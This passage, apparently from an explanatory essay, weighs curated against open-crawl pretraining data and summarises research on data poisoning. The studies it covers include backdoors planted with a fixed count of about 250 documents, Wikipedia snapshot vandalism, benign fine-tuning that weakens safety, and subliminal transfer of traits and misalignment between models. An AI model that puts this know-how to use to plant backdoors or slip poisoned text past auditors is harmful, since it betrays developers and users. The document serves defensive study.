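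Wikipedia has a different weakness. Its editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve any vandalism present when a page is copied. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. This matters because developers rely on Wikipedia most in languages where other text is scarce. The team calculated these percentages from records of past edits and changed nothing on the site. Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these percentages. The team also checked two image collections for signs that anyone had exploited expired domains and found none.

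An attacker may need very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Here, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

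In a corpus of 10 million documents and one of 1 billion, the shares would be

250 / 10,000,000 = 0.0025%, or one document in 40,000

250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000025%, or one document in 4 million

The experiments suggest that 250 planted documents would be enough in either corpus. If their share of the corpus decided the outcome, an attacker would need 25,000 in the larger one to match 250 in the smaller one. A small corpus is therefore no more exposed than a huge crawl just because each planted document makes up a larger share of it.

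Planted documents are harder to find in the larger corpus. An auditor who reads 10,000 random documents has about a 22% chance of drawing at least one planted document from the smaller corpus, but only a 0.25% chance from the larger. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 120,000 documents from the smaller corpus or 12 million from the larger, and would still have to recognise the planted text.

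A smaller vetted corpus is safer if outsiders can't write to its sources and somebody checks the copy used for training. It is not much safer if only the source's name was vetted. The Common Pile includes Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and GitHub, which all publish text from strangers. Repetition might also help an attacker, if training on one planted document ten times has the same effect as training on ten different ones. Souly and colleagues' main experiments don't settle whether it does.

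Their result has other limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents to teach. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on clean text. It roughly followed

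relative rise in perplexity = C × ε^a

where C and a vary with the size of the model and the length of training. The weight of each source matters here. Corrupting 6.5% of Wikipedia would spoil about 5% of BERT's training text, 0.1% of the Pile and 0.003% of Olmo 3's text.

Some defences take little effort. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a Wikipedia snapshot would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Curators who distribute datasets as lists of web addresses can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, so that developers can reject any file that has changed. But most changes are innocent, so this check also rejects many harmless files. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints.

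### Harmless-looking data

Approved data can weaken a model's safety even if nobody has planted anything malicious in it. Most of the evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, where developers already use fairly small, approved datasets.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied the 939,343 training examples behind Tülu 3, the open post-training recipe. For each example they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on it would change a model's parameters. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. For comparison, they had a language model read every example and removed the 20% it judged least safe. The table shows how often, in percent, an automated attack succeeded against models trained on each version of the data.

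| Model | All examples | Filtered by content | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion parameters | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Judging examples by their content barely helped, but the gradient filter lowered the attack success rate for all three models and mostly preserved their other abilities. The examples it removed included failed attempts to run code, arithmetic told as a story and simple programming tasks. Reddy and colleagues suspect that very direct answers teach a model to comply immediately, but they call the pattern only suggestive. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Luxi He and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on 100 carefully selected harmless examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

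The language of harmless training examples can also affect a model's safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 English examples by hand for anything related to safety, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. After training in Portuguese, one of Google's Gemma 3 models complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training the same model in English hardly changed its answers to English requests. Some other models complied with fewer harmful requests, including the smallest, whose general quality may simply have declined. A developer who approves a dataset in English and tests only in English could miss these changes.

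The evidence that ordinary data makes models misaligned, rather than just easier to attack, is much weaker. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned models on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, that had all passed OpenAI's moderation filter. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on 15 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Misaligned answers rose by an average of 2.1 percentage points in a four-billion-parameter model and 1.3 points in GPT-4.1, and hardly at all in the strongest model. The average treats decreases as zero, so random variation alone would produce a positive figure. Deleting about a quarter of the conversations at random doubled the effect in the small model and nearly halved it in GPT-4.1, which also suggests that the results are noisy. In 1,500 longer simulated conversations, GPT-4.1's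 average score for concerning behaviour rose from 2.82 to 2.95 on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues offer stronger evidence about inspection. They mixed harmless examples with some in which an assistant flattered the user and others in which it deliberately gave poor programming help. A classifier that read each example found only 2% of the examples of deliberately poor help. When given a forecast of the harm the dataset might do, it found 21%.

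A publisher's reputation offers little protection against data of this kind, because a careful editor would have no reason to reject it. It is unclear whether similar effects arise in pretraining, where each example has far less influence.

### Text written by other models

Some developers try to get clean text by having a language model write or rewrite it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) builds on subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those lists. The second copy chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although the lists never mentioned owls. Misaligned behaviour passed from model to model in the same way, even after the team removed numbers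 with unpleasant associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model can also pass on a preference through ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. For each animal, they then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than in a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. The gain was 11 points for eagles and under 3 for wolves and elephants, and the result for owls could have been due to chance. Training on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases of insults to dolphins still raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points.

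Checking such text one dataset at a time may also fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists generated by a copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested with other names or none, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It apparently learned from the contrast what was special about the first 5,000. An auditor who tested those lists alone would have approved them, and adding clean data of the same kind would have made the problem worse, although unrelated data weakened the effect.

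Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning threatens real corpora. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which prose carried a trait between different model designs, though in its own experiments traits mostly faded or held steady over successive generations of models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can reappear as a related one, which a test for the original trait would miss.

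Developers of a synthetic "clean" corpus would be wise to vet the model that writes the text as well as the text itself. Generating the text with a model from a different family than the one being trained probably lowers the risk further. Both precautions also apply to machine-written safety material, such as refusal dialogues and stories about well-behaved AI systems.

### Ordinary error

Reputable sources also contain honest mistakes, often the same ones. After the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported in 1923 that human cells have 48 chromosomes, textbooks repeated the number for three decades. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed that it was 46. Vetting textbooks in 1950 would not have caught the error, because the people doing the vetting believed it too. Krestnikov's models were also vulnerable to this kind of error, which is repeated consistently across sources.

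A trusted journal may retract a paper years after a developer has collected it. *The Lancet* published a paper in 1998 that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and retracted it in 2010. A developer who had approved the journal and collected its articles in 2009 would have included the paper without a warning. Even now, a corpus can contain an unmarked copy of a retracted paper, along with older articles that cite it as sound.

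Official guidance goes out of date too. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against giving peanuts to children at high risk of allergies before the age of three. A large trial in 2015 found that eating peanuts early prevented most peanut allergies in high-risk infants, and US guidelines changed in 2017. Both the old and new advice came from respected bodies, so a dataset selected by institution would include both. Unless the dates are clear, a model trained on it has little basis for favoring the newer advice.

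Training on old text can affect more than the facts a model states. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Each request began with "Michael". After this training, only 8% of the model's answers to unrelated questions that mentioned Michael sounded like the 19th century. Adding examples with other users' names and current bird names raised this to 72%. This was narrow fine-tuning, and a whole book from 1838 contains many other signs of its age. Still, the result is a reason to label the old books in a corpus like the Common Pile with their dates.

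A model trained only on reliable text might also treat text as reliable too readily, much as models trained without toxic pages became worse at recognising toxicity. Fan and colleagues' experiment with removing news publishers hints at the opposite, that training on good journalism makes a model somewhat more sceptical. Neither result comes from a model trained only on approved sources.

### Comparison with an open crawl

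Supporters of curation can reply that an open crawl has all these problems too, and they are clearly right that it gives attackers far more ways in. One of the image collections that Carlini and colleagues examined drew on 5.6 million domains, and anyone can register another for a few dollars. If the list were limited to edited books and journals, an attacker would have to get 250 documents past editors or break into a publisher's systems. Curation's advantage shrinks if the list includes platforms that anyone can edit, and it may disappear if the attacker is a government that already supplies articles to approved newspapers.

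Each site makes up a smaller share of a broad web crawl than of a curated dataset. This limits the general damage from a compromised site and the influence of any one publisher's mistakes, but it does little against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of documents, however large the dataset. When experts share an error, the crawl helps only if someone outside the approved list published a correction, and even then the correction may be hard to pick out among many worse claims.

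Malicious changes are easier to detect in curated sources than on the open web, provided somebody checks for them. Wikipedia has editors who look for vandalism, and journals issue retractions, whereas Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted curator who could spot a malicious change. They suggest that developers could accept a web item only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on all of them. But this rule would also discard most personal writing, which appears only once, and it would let through the state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues found copied across the Chinese web.
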